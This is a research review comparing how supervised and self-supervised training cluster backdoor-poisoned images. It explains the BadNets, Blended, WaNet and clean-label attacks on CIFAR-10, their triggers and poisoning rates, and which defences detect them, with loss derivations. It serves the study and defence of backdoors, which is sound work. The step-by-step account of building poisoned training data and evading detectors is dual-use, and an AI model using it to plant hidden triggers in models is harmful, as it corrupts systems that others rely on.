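# How supervised and self-supervised training change the clustering of backdoored inputs

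## Backdoor poisoning and the two ways of training an encoder

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in an image classifier during training. The classifier still sorts ordinary pictures correctly, but it assigns pictures containing a pattern chosen by the attacker (the trigger) to a class the attacker also chose (the target class). In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a backdoored classifier to recognise US traffic signs, then photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it as the trigger. The classifier labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

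In that scenario the victim hands the whole training process to the attacker, but an attacker can succeed with much less access. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 altered photographs to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. The trained model then identified over 90% of the faces carrying their trigger as the person they had chosen. Their attacker doesn't know the model or the rest of the training data. Most of what follows concerns this kind of data poisoning, in which the attacker edits some training examples and the victim does the training.

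### One poisoned image

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a small standard benchmark of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as bird, frog or horse. Suppose the attacker wants "bird" as the target class and picks a training photograph of a horse. He overwrites a 3-by-3 block of pixels in one corner with a fixed black-and-white pattern and changes the label from "horse" to "bird". The photograph is now a poisoned sample, and horse is its source class. He does the same to a few dozen other random images and puts them all back in the training set.

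The victim then trains as usual. The horse, frog and truck in the poisoned images don't help the network predict "bird", but the corner pattern does every time, so the network learns it. At test time, the network classifies a new photograph of a frog as "frog", and the same photograph with the pattern in its corner as "bird". About 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough for Turner and colleagues. A victim who checks the model on clean held-out pictures will probably notice nothing. When Gu and colleagues backdoored a classifier of handwritten digits, its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

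In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes images from other classes and relabels them as the target class. The attack is easy to spot on inspection because the labels are visibly wrong, such as a horse labelled "bird". Even a crude filter can narrow down which images to inspect. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and used its loss to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300 images with the highest loss.

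Clean-label poisoning avoids the giveaway. The attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Simply stamping the pattern on birds hardly works, though, because the network can already recognise a bird by its looks and gains little from the pattern. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of a class's training images, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. Their remedy was to spoil the image's usefulness first. Before adding the trigger, they replaced the image $x$ with

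$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}(x', y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of a separate classifier that the attacker trained beforehand, and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of the change, measured in the norm $p$. The result is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that makes the picture as hard as possible to classify. A person can still see a bird, but the bird is harder for the network to recognize, so the trigger becomes the easier cue. With 75 images prepared this way, the attack had a success rate above 50% on half the classes.

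Four attacks recur in the literature on clustering:

- **BadNets** stamps a small fixed patch on the image and relabels it.
- **Blended**, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint overlay into the whole image, $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the overlay (a Hello Kitty cartoon, for instance) and $\alpha$ is a small blending weight.
- **WaNet**, which Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced in *WaNet*, bends the whole image with one smooth, barely visible warp.
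- **The label-consistent attack** is the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues, an adversarial perturbation followed by a patch.

WaNet also applies randomly disturbed versions of the warp to some training images and keeps their correct labels, which teaches the network to respond only to the chosen warp. Nguyen and Tran assumed an attacker who controls the training, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, found that the attack changes only the data and rebuilt it as plain poisoning. They ran all four attacks on CIFAR-10, with a 2-by-2 square as the patch and class number 3 as the target. They poisoned 5% of the training images, except in the label-consistent attack, where they poisoned 2.5%, or a quarter of the target class.

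### The encoder, the head and two losses

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, called the feature vector. The head, usually a single layer, turns that vector into one score per class. Each image is a point in the feature space, the space of all vectors the encoder can produce, and two images are close in that space when their vectors are similar. The head receives only the feature vector, so two images at almost the same point get almost the same scores, even if they look very different to a person.

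Supervised training adjusts both parts together, from end to end, to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i), \qquad p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(s_c(x))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(s_k(x))}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, and $y_i$ is the label listed for it in the training set. $K$ is the number of classes, ten in this case, and $s_c(x)$ is the head's score for class $c$. The second formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. An image adds about 0.1 to the sum if its listed label gets probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if that label gets 0.01.

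The loss decreases as the network's output agrees more closely with the listed label, and it has no term for whether that label is right or what evidence the network used. For the poisoned horse, the loss falls only as the feature vector moves to a place where the head scores "bird" highest.

Self-supervised training does without labels and makes a task from the images themselves. The most common kind in this literature is contrastive training, and its standard example is SimCLR, which *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced. SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered views of each by random cropping and resizing, colour distortion and blurring. Such alterations go by the name of augmentations. All $2N$ views pass through the encoder and then through a small extra network, the projection head, which gives each view a vector $z$.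 (The projection head serves only this training task and produces no class scores.) For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}[k \neq i]\,\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

and SimCLR averages it over all such pairs, in both orders. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[k \neq i]$ is 1 except when $k$ equals $i$, so a view is never compared with itself. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss separates more similar from less similar views.

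The SimCLR paper calls this loss NT-Xent, for normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy. Other papers, including *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), write it as a case of InfoNCE, the more general name for losses of this form.

The loss is low when a view is much more similar to its partner than to any other view in the batch. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 images, or 1,024 views, so each view has one positive (its partner) and 1,022 negatives (the other views). If a view were equally similar to all of them, the loss would be the natural logarithm of 1,023, or 6.9. With a similarity of 1 to the partner and 0 to every negative, the loss drops to 4.9 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.05 at a temperature of 0.1.

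SimCLR counts every view of every other image as a negative, so it pushes the views of one horse away from those of another horse just as it pushes them away from those of a truck. Horses can group together only indirectly, through visual properties that they share and that survive augmentation. The loss doesn't use the label $y$, so a poisoned horse differs from a clean one only by a few odd pixels in the corner. When the victim trains an encoder this way on a dirty-label dataset, the attacker's relabelling therefore has no effect on the encoder.

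MoCo and BYOL often appear alongside SimCLR. MoCo (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*) takes its negatives from a queue of vectors from earlier batches. A slowly updated average of the encoder computes these vectors. BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent; Grill and colleagues, 2020) uses no negative pairs. It trains one network to predict the vector that a slowly updated copy of that network gives to the other view of the same image. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) still classify BYOL as contrastive in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, as do most papers on backdoors.

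None of these methods produces a classifier by itself. Someone still has to fit a head to the labels afterwards, including the poisoned ones. When a defender deliberately separates the two steps, this is called decoupled training.

### Measuring an attack and picturing the feature space

Two numbers describe how well an attack has worked. Write $h(x)$ for the class that the finished classifier assigns to $x$, $T(x)$ for $x$ with the trigger added, and $y_t$ for the target class. Over test images $x$ with true class $y$,

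$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[\,h(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\,], \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[\,h(x) = y\,].$$

The condition $y \neq y_t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits this condition and averages over all test images. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images are in the target class, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% by the survey's formula and 0% with the condition. The difference is negligible for a strong attack, but it matters when researchers report that a defense has reduced the rate to a few percent.

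An attacker wants both numbers high. With ordinary supervised training and no defense, Huang and colleagues measured the following on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Poisoning | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | dirty-label | 100% | 94.92% |
| Blended | dirty-label | 98.25% | 94.14% |
| WaNet | dirty-label | 98.64% | 94.29% |
| Label-consistent ($\varepsilon = 16$) | clean-label | 99.33% | 94.90% |

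Neither number shows where the triggered images lie in the feature space. To see this, researchers usually flatten the space into a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008. For each image, t-SNE converts the distances to all other images into probabilities that they are its neighbours. It then moves points on the map until their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as it can. It penalises placing close neighbours far apart heavily, but placing distant images close together only lightly.

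A t-SNE plot preserves local neighbourhoods fairly well, so points that are close together on it were mostly neighbours in the feature space. Larger distances are less reliable. The method spreads out dense groups and compresses sparse ones, so the size of a cluster on the plot means little, and a wide gap between two clusters is no evidence that they are far apart in the feature space. Changing the random start, or the setting for how many neighbours count, can split one group or merge two.

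The choice of points also affects how the plots can be compared. Huang and colleagues plotted a tenth of the clean images for both kinds of network, but they plotted all the poisoned samples for the supervised networks and only 30% of them for the self-supervised ones. At a 5% poisoning rate, poisoned samples would make up about a third of the points in a supervised plot and about a seventh in a self-supervised one. The density of poisoned samples is therefore not comparable between the two, and it is safer to compare which points they lie next to.

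A defender also needs to know which images a triggered image lands beside under each way of training the encoder. If the poisoned horse lies in a separate cluster with poisoned frogs and trucks, a head can label the whole cluster "bird" with little loss of accuracy on clean images, so the backdoor works, but the defender may be able to find the cluster and delete it. Huang and colleagues report that training without labels instead places the horse among clean horses. A head can then hardly label it "bird" without misclassifying its neighbours, and a "bird" label among clean horses is itself a warning sign.

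## The same poisoned images under supervised and self-supervised training

Huang and colleagues compared supervised and self-supervised training in four t-SNE plots. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with BadNets and, separately, with the label-consistent attack, then trained two copies of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on each poisoned set. One copy learned from images and labels through supervised training, and the other learned from the images alone through SimCLR. They used the output of the last residual unit, the encoder's final block of layers, as each image's feature vector.

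In both supervised plots, the poisoned samples form their own cluster. Under BadNets, horses, frogs and trucks with the patch in the corner lie next to one another, away from clean images of the same classes. Huang and colleagues describe the poisoned samples in the SimCLR plots as lying close to images of their true class.

The plots come with no distances, neighbour counts or cluster scores. With t-SNE alone, the finding is mostly about which points lie next to each other, not how far apart the groups are. Each plot also shows a single trained network, so the plots don't show how much the clustering varies between training runs.

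### Differences besides the labels

The supervised and SimCLR runs differed in several ways:

| | Supervised network | SimCLR encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy on the listed labels | NT-Xent, no labels |
| Epochs (passes through the training set) | 200 | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 128 | 512 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Augmentation | mild, such as random crops and flips | crops with resizing, flips, colour distortion, blur |
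| Between the plotted features and the loss | the classification head | the projection head |
| Poisoned samples plotted | all | 30% |

Plotting fewer poisoned samples is the least worrying difference, because thinning out a tight cluster doesn't move its members in among the clean horses.

Training length probably isn't the explanation either. When Huang and colleagues built a defense on this finding, they trained SimCLR for only 100 epochs, half as long as the supervised network, and still kept the attack success rate below 2%. A plot discussed below suggests that under supervised training, triggered inputs can form a separate group after as few as 20 epochs.

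Augmentation is a more serious problem. The trigger is added before augmentation, so every crop or recolouring affects the trigger as well as the horse. A SimCLR crop can remove the corner patch from a view, and colour distortion and blur alter whatever remains. Huang and colleagues argue that these strong augmentations damage the trigger and make it unlearnable. Their plots therefore compare training with labels and mild augmentation to training without labels and with strong augmentation, so either the missing labels or the stronger augmentation could have broken up the cluster. A supervised network trained with SimCLR's augmentations would help to separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

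### How separate the cluster is in supervised features

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) provide a second supervised plot in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*. Their trigger strengthens a few frequencies in the image's colour channels, which leaves a faint repeating pattern across the whole image. They added it to 1% of the training data, drawn from all classes, and trained a supervised classifier for 20 epochs. The classifier reached 100% attack success and 83% clean accuracy. In the t-SNE plot, the triggered inputs lie well apart from the clean target-class inputs, although the classifier gives both groups the same label.

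This plot shows test images, whereas Huang and colleagues plotted training images. The separate region is therefore not just a place where the network stores poisoned samples that it has memorised, since new images with the trigger land there too. The plot also shows that two groups can share a label without sharing a location. With 83% clean accuracy, though, this network was much less accurate than those of Huang and colleagues. (The matching SimCLR plot in the same paper uses an attack built for contrastive training, and there the triggered inputs mix with the target class.)

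Detection methods can roughly measure the separation. Li and colleagues applied SCAn, which looks for statistical anomalies in the features, to two supervised backdoors. When set to wrongly flag 0.5% of clean inputs, SCAn caught 97% of the inputs with a 5-by-5 patch but only 63% of those with the frequency trigger.

The success of Activation Clustering, which splits the feature vectors of each class into two groups and looks for a poisoned one, also depends on the type of trigger. When Huang and colleagues ran it on supervised features, it removed every poisoned sample for BadNets and Blended, but none for WaNet or the label-consistent attack. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (Wang, Karami and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for its own poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. After Activation Clustering had filtered the data and a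 classifier was retrained on it, the attack with a BadNets patch succeeded 3.2% of the time, down from 98.4%. The WaNet attack succeeded 68.9% of the time, about the same as without filtering.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a supervised network can place triggered images close to clean target-class ones when the trigger covers the whole image. This can't be the full explanation, because the Blended overlay that Huang and colleagues used also covers the whole image, and Activation Clustering found all the images poisoned with it. Still, the separate cluster is best established for small patches. Some attackers also try to prevent this cluster from forming even under supervised training, as Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) describe in *LFPD*.

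### Counting neighbours in self-supervised features

Wang and colleagues also made the most direct measurement of clustering under self-supervised training. They relabelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the target class, stamped each with a 3-by-3 noise patch, and trained a ResNet-18 encoder on the whole training set with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs. For every training image, they found the 2,500 nearest neighbours in the feature space and checked whether the most common label among them matched the image's own. The labels matched for 88.95% of the clean images and 3.2% of the poisoned ones. A second score, which gives closer neighbours more weight, was 89.14% for clean images and 2.9% for poisoned ones.

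These numbers make a single trigger cluster unlikely. If the 1,000 poisoned images were tightly clustered, each would have the other 999, all labelled as the target class, among its 2,500 neighbours. The target class would then win the vote unless another class supplied at least 1,000 of the remaining 1,501. That could happen if the cluster lay right beside one large class, but a simpler explanation is that the poisoned images are scattered among their source classes.

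The 3.2% is also close to what clean images would give. The majority vote of a clean image's neighbours is wrong about 11% of the time. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would win about 1.2% of the votes. The rate may be higher than that because the patch pulls a few images towards the target class, or because these classes are easier to confuse than average.

Wang and colleagues report how often the neighbours disagree with the false label, but not how often they agree on the source class. The test also uses 2,500 neighbours, half the size of a class, which is too many to reveal small clusters. If the poisoned images came evenly from the other nine classes, there would be about 111 patched horses. These could sit together at the edge of the horse region, and most of their 2,500 neighbours could still be clean horses. The test supports the claim that poisoned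 images stay near their source classes, but it can't show that the trigger has no effect on the features.

Huang and colleagues plotted the encoder's output, while Wang and colleagues measured similarity after the projection head. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the choice of layer.

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a less direct replication in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*. They treated 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as labelled and poisoned a tenth of them with a 5-by-5 BadNets patch. After training a SimCLR encoder on the labelled and unlabelled images together, they divided the labelled ones into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They replaced each image's original label with the majority label of its group, then used the new labels to start several rounds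 of self-training, in which a classifier learns from labels predicted by an earlier version of itself.

There were 1,000 poisoned images, about as many as in a whole class. If they had formed their own cluster, k-means could easily have made it one of the ten groups, and its majority label would have been the target class. The final classifier's attack success rate was 0.92%. When the starting labels came instead from a supervised network trained on the poisoned labels, the rate was still 100% after self-training.

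The result is consistent with the neighbour counts, but it is weak evidence about clustering because Pal and colleagues report only how the finished classifier behaves, not which images were in each group. They also call the experiment preliminary. The groups matched the true classes imperfectly, and clean accuracy fell from 81.65% to 71.95%.

Huang and colleagues scored the same poisoned images in both feature spaces but used a different method in each. On supervised features, they used Spectral Signatures, which finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the images farthest out along it. On SimCLR features, they trained a classification head on the given labels and removed the images with the highest loss. The table gives the share of poisoned images among the first 750 that each method removed from the target class.

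| Attack | Share expected by chance | Spectral Signatures, supervised features | Head loss, SimCLR features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | about 33% | 93.2% | 97.6% |
| Blended | about 33% | 10.5% | 94.7% |
| WaNet | about 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 25% | 4.4% | 37.1% |

For the three dirty-label attacks, the head loss works because the false label looks implausible given where the image lies in feature space. This extends the result from patches to an overlay and a warp. However, the columns aren't a fair comparison of clustering, because Spectral Signatures searches for outliers within a class, while the head loss directly measures how poorly a label fits.

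### The clean-label puzzle

In the label-consistent attack, the poisoned images labelled "bird" do show birds. Huang and colleagues state in the caption to their plots, which covers both attacks, that poisoned images lie close to images of their true class. If so, the poisoned birds in this attack must lie among clean birds.

An appendix to the same paper gives a different description. There, the poisoned samples of the label-consistent attack are scattered into different areas of the SimCLR feature space, much like those of a dirty-label attack, even though they all come from one class. Huang and colleagues attribute the scatter to the adversarial perturbation, which they argue makes a bird resemble images from other classes to a network. If so, poisoned birds should lie beside frogs or trucks, and the caption would be wrong for this attack.

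The explanation assumes that the perturbation also shifts an image's features in a SimCLR encoder, but Huang and colleagues don't measure how far. The attacker computes the perturbation against a separate supervised classifier. Pal and colleagues, who used a similar clean-label attack, say the perturbation is meant to push the learned features away from the true class, but they also computed it on a supervised network. It may have much less effect on a SimCLR encoder, which is trained on cropped, blurred and recoloured versions of the perturbed images.

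The head's losses on the perturbed images partly answer this. Of the 375 target-class images with the highest loss, 43% were poisoned, compared with 25% expected by chance and 100% for BadNets. If most of the perturbed images lay deep inside other classes, their losses should have been about as high as those of the patched horses, but they were clearly lower.

Yet the perturbed images don't look like typical members of their class either. Only 13 of the 1,250 were among the 25,000 training images with the lowest loss, compared with 625 if they had been spread evenly. This may be partly because the target class is hard to recognise, in which case many of its clean images would also have a high loss. The paper doesn't report how many of those clean images were among the 25,000.

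The perturbed images most plausibly lie around the edges of their own class, with some spilling into others, which would loosely fit both descriptions. But loss is only a proxy for position, and two further measurements would help show where the images lie: the share of clean target-class images among each poisoned image's nearest neighbours, and the same share for images that carry the patch without the perturbation. If the patch-only images also mixed with clean birds and didn't gather around the trigger, the perturbation wouldn't be needed to explain why no trigger cluster forms.

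The supervised half of the clean-label comparison is uncertain too. The plot shows a separate cluster, but Activation Clustering found none of the 1,250 poisoned images, and Spectral Signatures did worse than random selection. The poisoned images may lie next to one another but also close to the clean images of the class. The t-SNE map could make such a group look more isolated than it is, and these two detectors could easily miss it.

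### Self-supervised methods other than SimCLR

Huang and colleagues repeated their defense with BYOL and MoCo v2. The attack success rate was at most 1.3% for all four attacks, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on SimCLR. These rates are for the final classifier, after the defense has filtered the training data and fine-tuned the network. They reported no plots or neighbour counts for these runs.

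*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) examines MoCo v2 using photographs from ten categories, including Rottweilers. When the encoder was trained on clean data, t-SNE spread the patched images almost evenly across the map. When it was trained on data poisoned to target Rottweilers, the patched images lay close to clean images of Rottweilers. Backdoored inputs can therefore cluster even without labels if the attacker designs the poison for self-supervised training.

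All of these methods are contrastive in the broad sense used here. Wang and colleagues also tried a plain autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and learns to reconstruct the image from it. With its features, the neighbours agreed with the label for only 5.3% of the poisoned images, close to SimCLR's 3.2%, but also for only 22.31% of the clean images. The autoencoder's feature space hardly groups images by class, so we can't say that a patched horse lies among horses there. Removing the labels may prevent the false label from shaping the features, but it doesn't by itself place images with similar content near each other.

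Testing masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, would be more informative. They can learn useful features without colour distortion or blur, so testing them could help show how much of the dispersal is due to missing labels and how much to SimCLR's augmentations. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested one.

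## Why labels gather triggered images and why their removal disperses them

Huang and colleagues attribute the clustering of triggered images to end-to-end supervised training. They argue that a large network has enough spare capacity to learn what the trigger looks like, and that supervised training then pulls the poisoned samples together and associates the trigger with the target class. They interpret their plots this way but don't derive the explanation. Most of it follows from the cross-entropy loss, but the loss alone doesn't require poisoned samples to cluster.

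### How a label moves a feature vector

Suppose the head is a single linear layer, so that class $c$ gets the score $s_c = w_c \cdot f + b_c$. Here $f$ is the image's feature vector, $w_c$ is the head's weight vector for the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. An image with the listed label $y$ adds the following to the cross-entropy loss:

$$-\log p_y = -s_y + \log \sum_{k} \exp(s_k)$$

The first term has slope $-w_y$ with respect to $f$. The slope of the second is the average of all the weight vectors, with each class counted according to its current probability. Together they give

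$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial f} = \sum_{c} p_c\, w_c - w_y.$$

Training moves the feature vector in the opposite direction. For an image labelled as the target class $t$, that direction is

$$\sum_{c \neq t} p_c\,(w_t - w_c).$$

Suppose the network gives a patched horse 90% for "horse" and 10% for "bird", its training label. The push on the horse's features is then $0.9\,(w_{\text{bird}} - w_{\text{horse}})$. A patched frog with 90% for "frog" and 10% for "bird" gets $0.9\,(w_{\text{bird}} - w_{\text{frog}})$. Both patched images move in the direction of the bird weights and away from the weights of their original classes. Every clean bird that the network hasn't yet learned also moves in the direction of the bird weights.

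Training changes the encoder's parameters, and each change shifts the feature vectors of many images at once. In the BadNets set-up of Huang and colleagues, 2,500 of the 50,000 training images carry the patch and are relabelled "bird". If they come evenly from the nine other classes, about 278 of them are horses, alongside some 4,700 clean horses. A change that makes horse-like shapes count towards "bird" would lower the loss on the 278 patched horses but raise it on the 4,700 clean ones. Making the patch count towards "bird" lowers the loss on all 2,500 patched images and raises it on almost no others. The patch is the one feature that the relabelled images share and that clean images lack, so the training updates add up for the patch and largely cancel for other features.

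The patch is also easy to learn. Li and colleagues compared supervised and contrastive attacks, and tracked the supervised loss on poisoned and clean data separately. The loss fell faster on the poisoned data for every type of trigger, and for some it dropped to almost zero within the first few epochs.

The labels do not force triggered images to join the clean images of the target class. The loss depends on the feature vector only through the class scores, and the softmax depends only on the differences between those scores. Ten classes have nine independent differences, while a ResNet-18 feature vector has 512 components. The feature vector can therefore move in at least 503 independent directions without changing the loss. Even in the remaining nine, it only has to reach a region where "bird" scores well above the other classes.

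Li and colleagues make the same point about the supervised objective. To check it, they combined triggered images with an equal number of images from each class, then found the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images. Under supervised training, triggered images were about as common among those neighbours as images of an unrelated class.

The most likely reason the two groups lie apart is that they look different. One group gets its high "bird" score from beaks and feathers and the other from a patch, and the loss doesn't reward the encoder for turning these into the same features.

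### How strongly the trigger must count

Wang and colleagues use a simpler model to estimate how strong the link between trigger and target class has to be. Their classifier is linear in the pixels, with the score $w_c \cdot x$ for class $c$. They assume that the attacker adds the same pattern $\Delta$ to every poisoned image, and that after training the listed label of each training image leads every other class by a margin of at least $m$. For an image $x$ from source class $s$ that now carries the trigger and the label $t$, this means

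$$w_t \cdot (x + \Delta) - w_s \cdot (x + \Delta) \geq m.$$

They then suppose that the classifier would also put the clean version in its true class by the same margin:

$$w_s \cdot x - w_t \cdot x \geq m.$$

Adding the two inequalities removes $x$ and leaves

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot \Delta \geq 2m.$$

The trigger has to shift the balance between the two classes by at least $2m$, whereas the ordinary features of the clean image need only supply $m$. Wang and colleagues conclude "loosely" that the trigger binds to the target class more strongly than normal features bind to their own class.

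Comparing $2m$ with $m$ doesn't quite establish this, because both are minimums and a clean horse might lead by far more than $m$. The first inequality on its own gives a better version of the argument. It rearranges to

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot \Delta \geq m + (w_s - w_t) \cdot x,$$

where the last term is the lead of "horse" over "bird" in the clean version of the same image. However large that lead is, the trigger has to overcome it and then add $m$. This version also avoids an assumption about images the classifier has never seen, since the attacker replaced the clean originals.

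The assumption of an additive trigger is harder to drop. A BadNets patch overwrites pixels, so the change it makes depends on the original pixels. WaNet's warp moves each image's own pixels, so no single pattern $\Delta$ describes the change. The inequality still holds for each image with its own change $\Delta_i$, but it no longer shows that one shared pattern produces the effect.

The rearranged inequality is also consistent with the weakness of clean-label attacks that use only a patch. If the ordinary features of a bird labelled "bird" already give that class a lead of $m$, the trigger doesn't need to contribute anything unless an adversarial perturbation first reduces the lead.

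The same reasoning works in the feature space of a deep network with a linear head, although Wang and colleagues don't apply it there. If the network classifies a clean horse as "horse" and its triggered copy as "bird", each by a margin of at least $m$, the two feature vectors must lie at least $2m / \|w_t - w_s\|$ apart. Dirty labels therefore force triggered images away from their clean originals, but they don't force a triggered horse and a triggered frog towards each other.

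Wang and colleagues present a saliency map for a deep network, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the network's decision. On a test image with the trigger, the map marked the trigger, and the rest of the image had little effect. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, but it is only one image, and a saliency map shows where the evidence is but doesn't measure its strength.

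### An illustration with three features

An invented example shows when these forces produce a cluster. Suppose an encoder has only three features, which respond to cats, dogs and the trigger. A clean cat is the point $(1, 0, 0)$ and a clean dog is $(0, 1, 0)$. Adding the trigger moves them to $(1, 0, a)$ and $(0, 1, a)$, where $a$ is how strongly the encoder responds to the trigger.

The triggered cat lies at distance $a$ from the clean cat and $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, from the triggered dog, so the trigger cluster appears once $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$. For example, the triggered cat has clean cats as its neighbours when $a$ is 0.5, but the triggered dog is closer when $a$ is 3.

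Now suppose that both triggered animals are labeled "bird", that the cat feature adds its own value to the "cat" score, and that the head's weight from the trigger to "bird" is also $a$. (In simple linear networks that start from small values, a feature and the head's weight on it grow at about the same rate.) A clean cat scores 1 for "cat" and 0 for "bird", a lead of 1. A triggered cat scores 1 for "cat" and $a^2$ for "bird", so "bird" also leads by 1 when $a = \sqrt{2}$. The encoder is therefore exactly at the threshold when the network fits the poisoned images as confidently as the clean ones, and past it when the network fits them more confidently. The loss falls faster on poisoned data, which suggests that real networks do pass the threshold, at least early in training.

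A deep network can also learn to weaken the cat feature whenever the trigger is present, because the gradient pushes a triggered cat away from the "cat" weights. If triggered animals keep only a share $r$ of their cat or dog feature, they lie $r\sqrt{2}$ apart, and a triggered cat lies $\sqrt{(1-r)^2 + a^2}$ from a clean one. With $r = 0.5$, a cluster forms once $a$ exceeds 0.5. Li and colleagues found signs of this weakening in successful supervised attacks, where the features of a triggered image shared little information with those of its clean version.

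If $a$ is larger than the usual distance between two real cats but smaller than the distance between cats and dogs, the triggered cats form their own small group within the cat region or at its edge. The 2,500-neighbour test of Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out this arrangement.

### What happens to the trigger without labels

SimCLR ignores labels, so its loss does not require the encoder to separate triggered cat images from clean ones. In the three-feature example, $a$ starts small because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the trigger changes the image very little, and SimCLR uses no labels that would increase $a$.

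Augmentation can push $a$ down further. Suppose the trigger survives in each of an image's two views with probability $q$, independently. The trigger feature is then $a$ in a view where it survives and 0 in a view where it doesn't. The two views disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, and when they do, the squared distance between them grows by $a^2$. On average, encoding the trigger therefore adds

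$$2q(1-q)\,a^2$$

to the squared distance between two views that the loss is trying to bring together. (SimCLR uses cosine similarity instead, but for vectors of length 1 the squared distance is just $2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}$.) The cost peaks at $a^2/2$ when the trigger survives half the time. It is zero when the trigger always survives, and also when it never does, since the encoder then never sees it.

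*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* tests this effect almost directly, using MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with the trigger added to about 650 images of the target class. After ordinary training, a classifier built on the encoder wrongly assigned an average of 461 triggered validation images to the target class. The researchers then trained with one view taken from each triggered image and the other from its clean original. The trigger could now appear in only one view of a pair, so whenever it appeared, it made the two views less alike. The number of wrong assignments fell to 52, compared with 23 for an encoder trained on clean data.

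The result supports the idea that the encoder learns a trigger when it appears in both views and largely ignores it when it appears in only one. Methods that don't align views were also much less vulnerable in the same paper. Jigsaw, which trains an encoder to put shuffled image pieces in order, averaged 58 wrong assignments, and RotNet, which trains it to recognise rotations, averaged 63. But their classifiers were only about 20% accurate on clean images, compared with 50% for MoCo v2.

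The alignment cost is only half of the contrastive loss. The other half pushes different images apart, and a feature that separates some images from the rest can help with that. What matters then is how reliably the feature appears in both views of the same image. If a share $\rho$ of the training images carries the trigger, the correlation between its presence in one view and in the other is

$$\frac{q(1-\rho)}{1-\rho q},$$

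which is close to $q$ when few images are poisoned. A trigger that always survives has a correlation of 1, so it is free to encode and may even help to reduce the loss.

### Where the augmentation account falls short

Comparing a trigger patch in the corner of an image with one in the centre would test whether cropping disperses the poisoned images. SimCLR's crops normally keep between 8% and 100% of an image's area. Assuming square crops of a CIFAR-10 image, I roughly calculate that a 3-by-3 patch survives whole about 7% of the time in the extreme corner and about 87% of the time in the centre. The correlation between views is then about 0.07 for the corner patch and 0.86 for the centre one. If cropping is the main cause of the dispersal, an encoder should learn the centre patch far more easily.

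Huang and colleagues tried five positions for the patch. After their full defense, the attack succeeded 0.51% of the time with the patch in the centre and between 0.53% and 1.41% of the time with it in a corner. The alignment loss is of similar size for both positions (about $0.23a^2$ in the centre and $0.13a^2$ in the corner), so a difference in that loss can't by itself account for these results. The defense evidently works without cropping the patch out of view. These rates are for the final classifier, though, and the features could still differ between positions.

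Triggers that cover the whole image are a harder test because cropping rarely removes them entirely. Every crop of a Blended image contains part of the overlay, and every crop of a WaNet image contains part of the warp, though two crops may show different parts. The full defense still reduced the attack success rate to 1.73% for Blended and 0.39% for WaNet.

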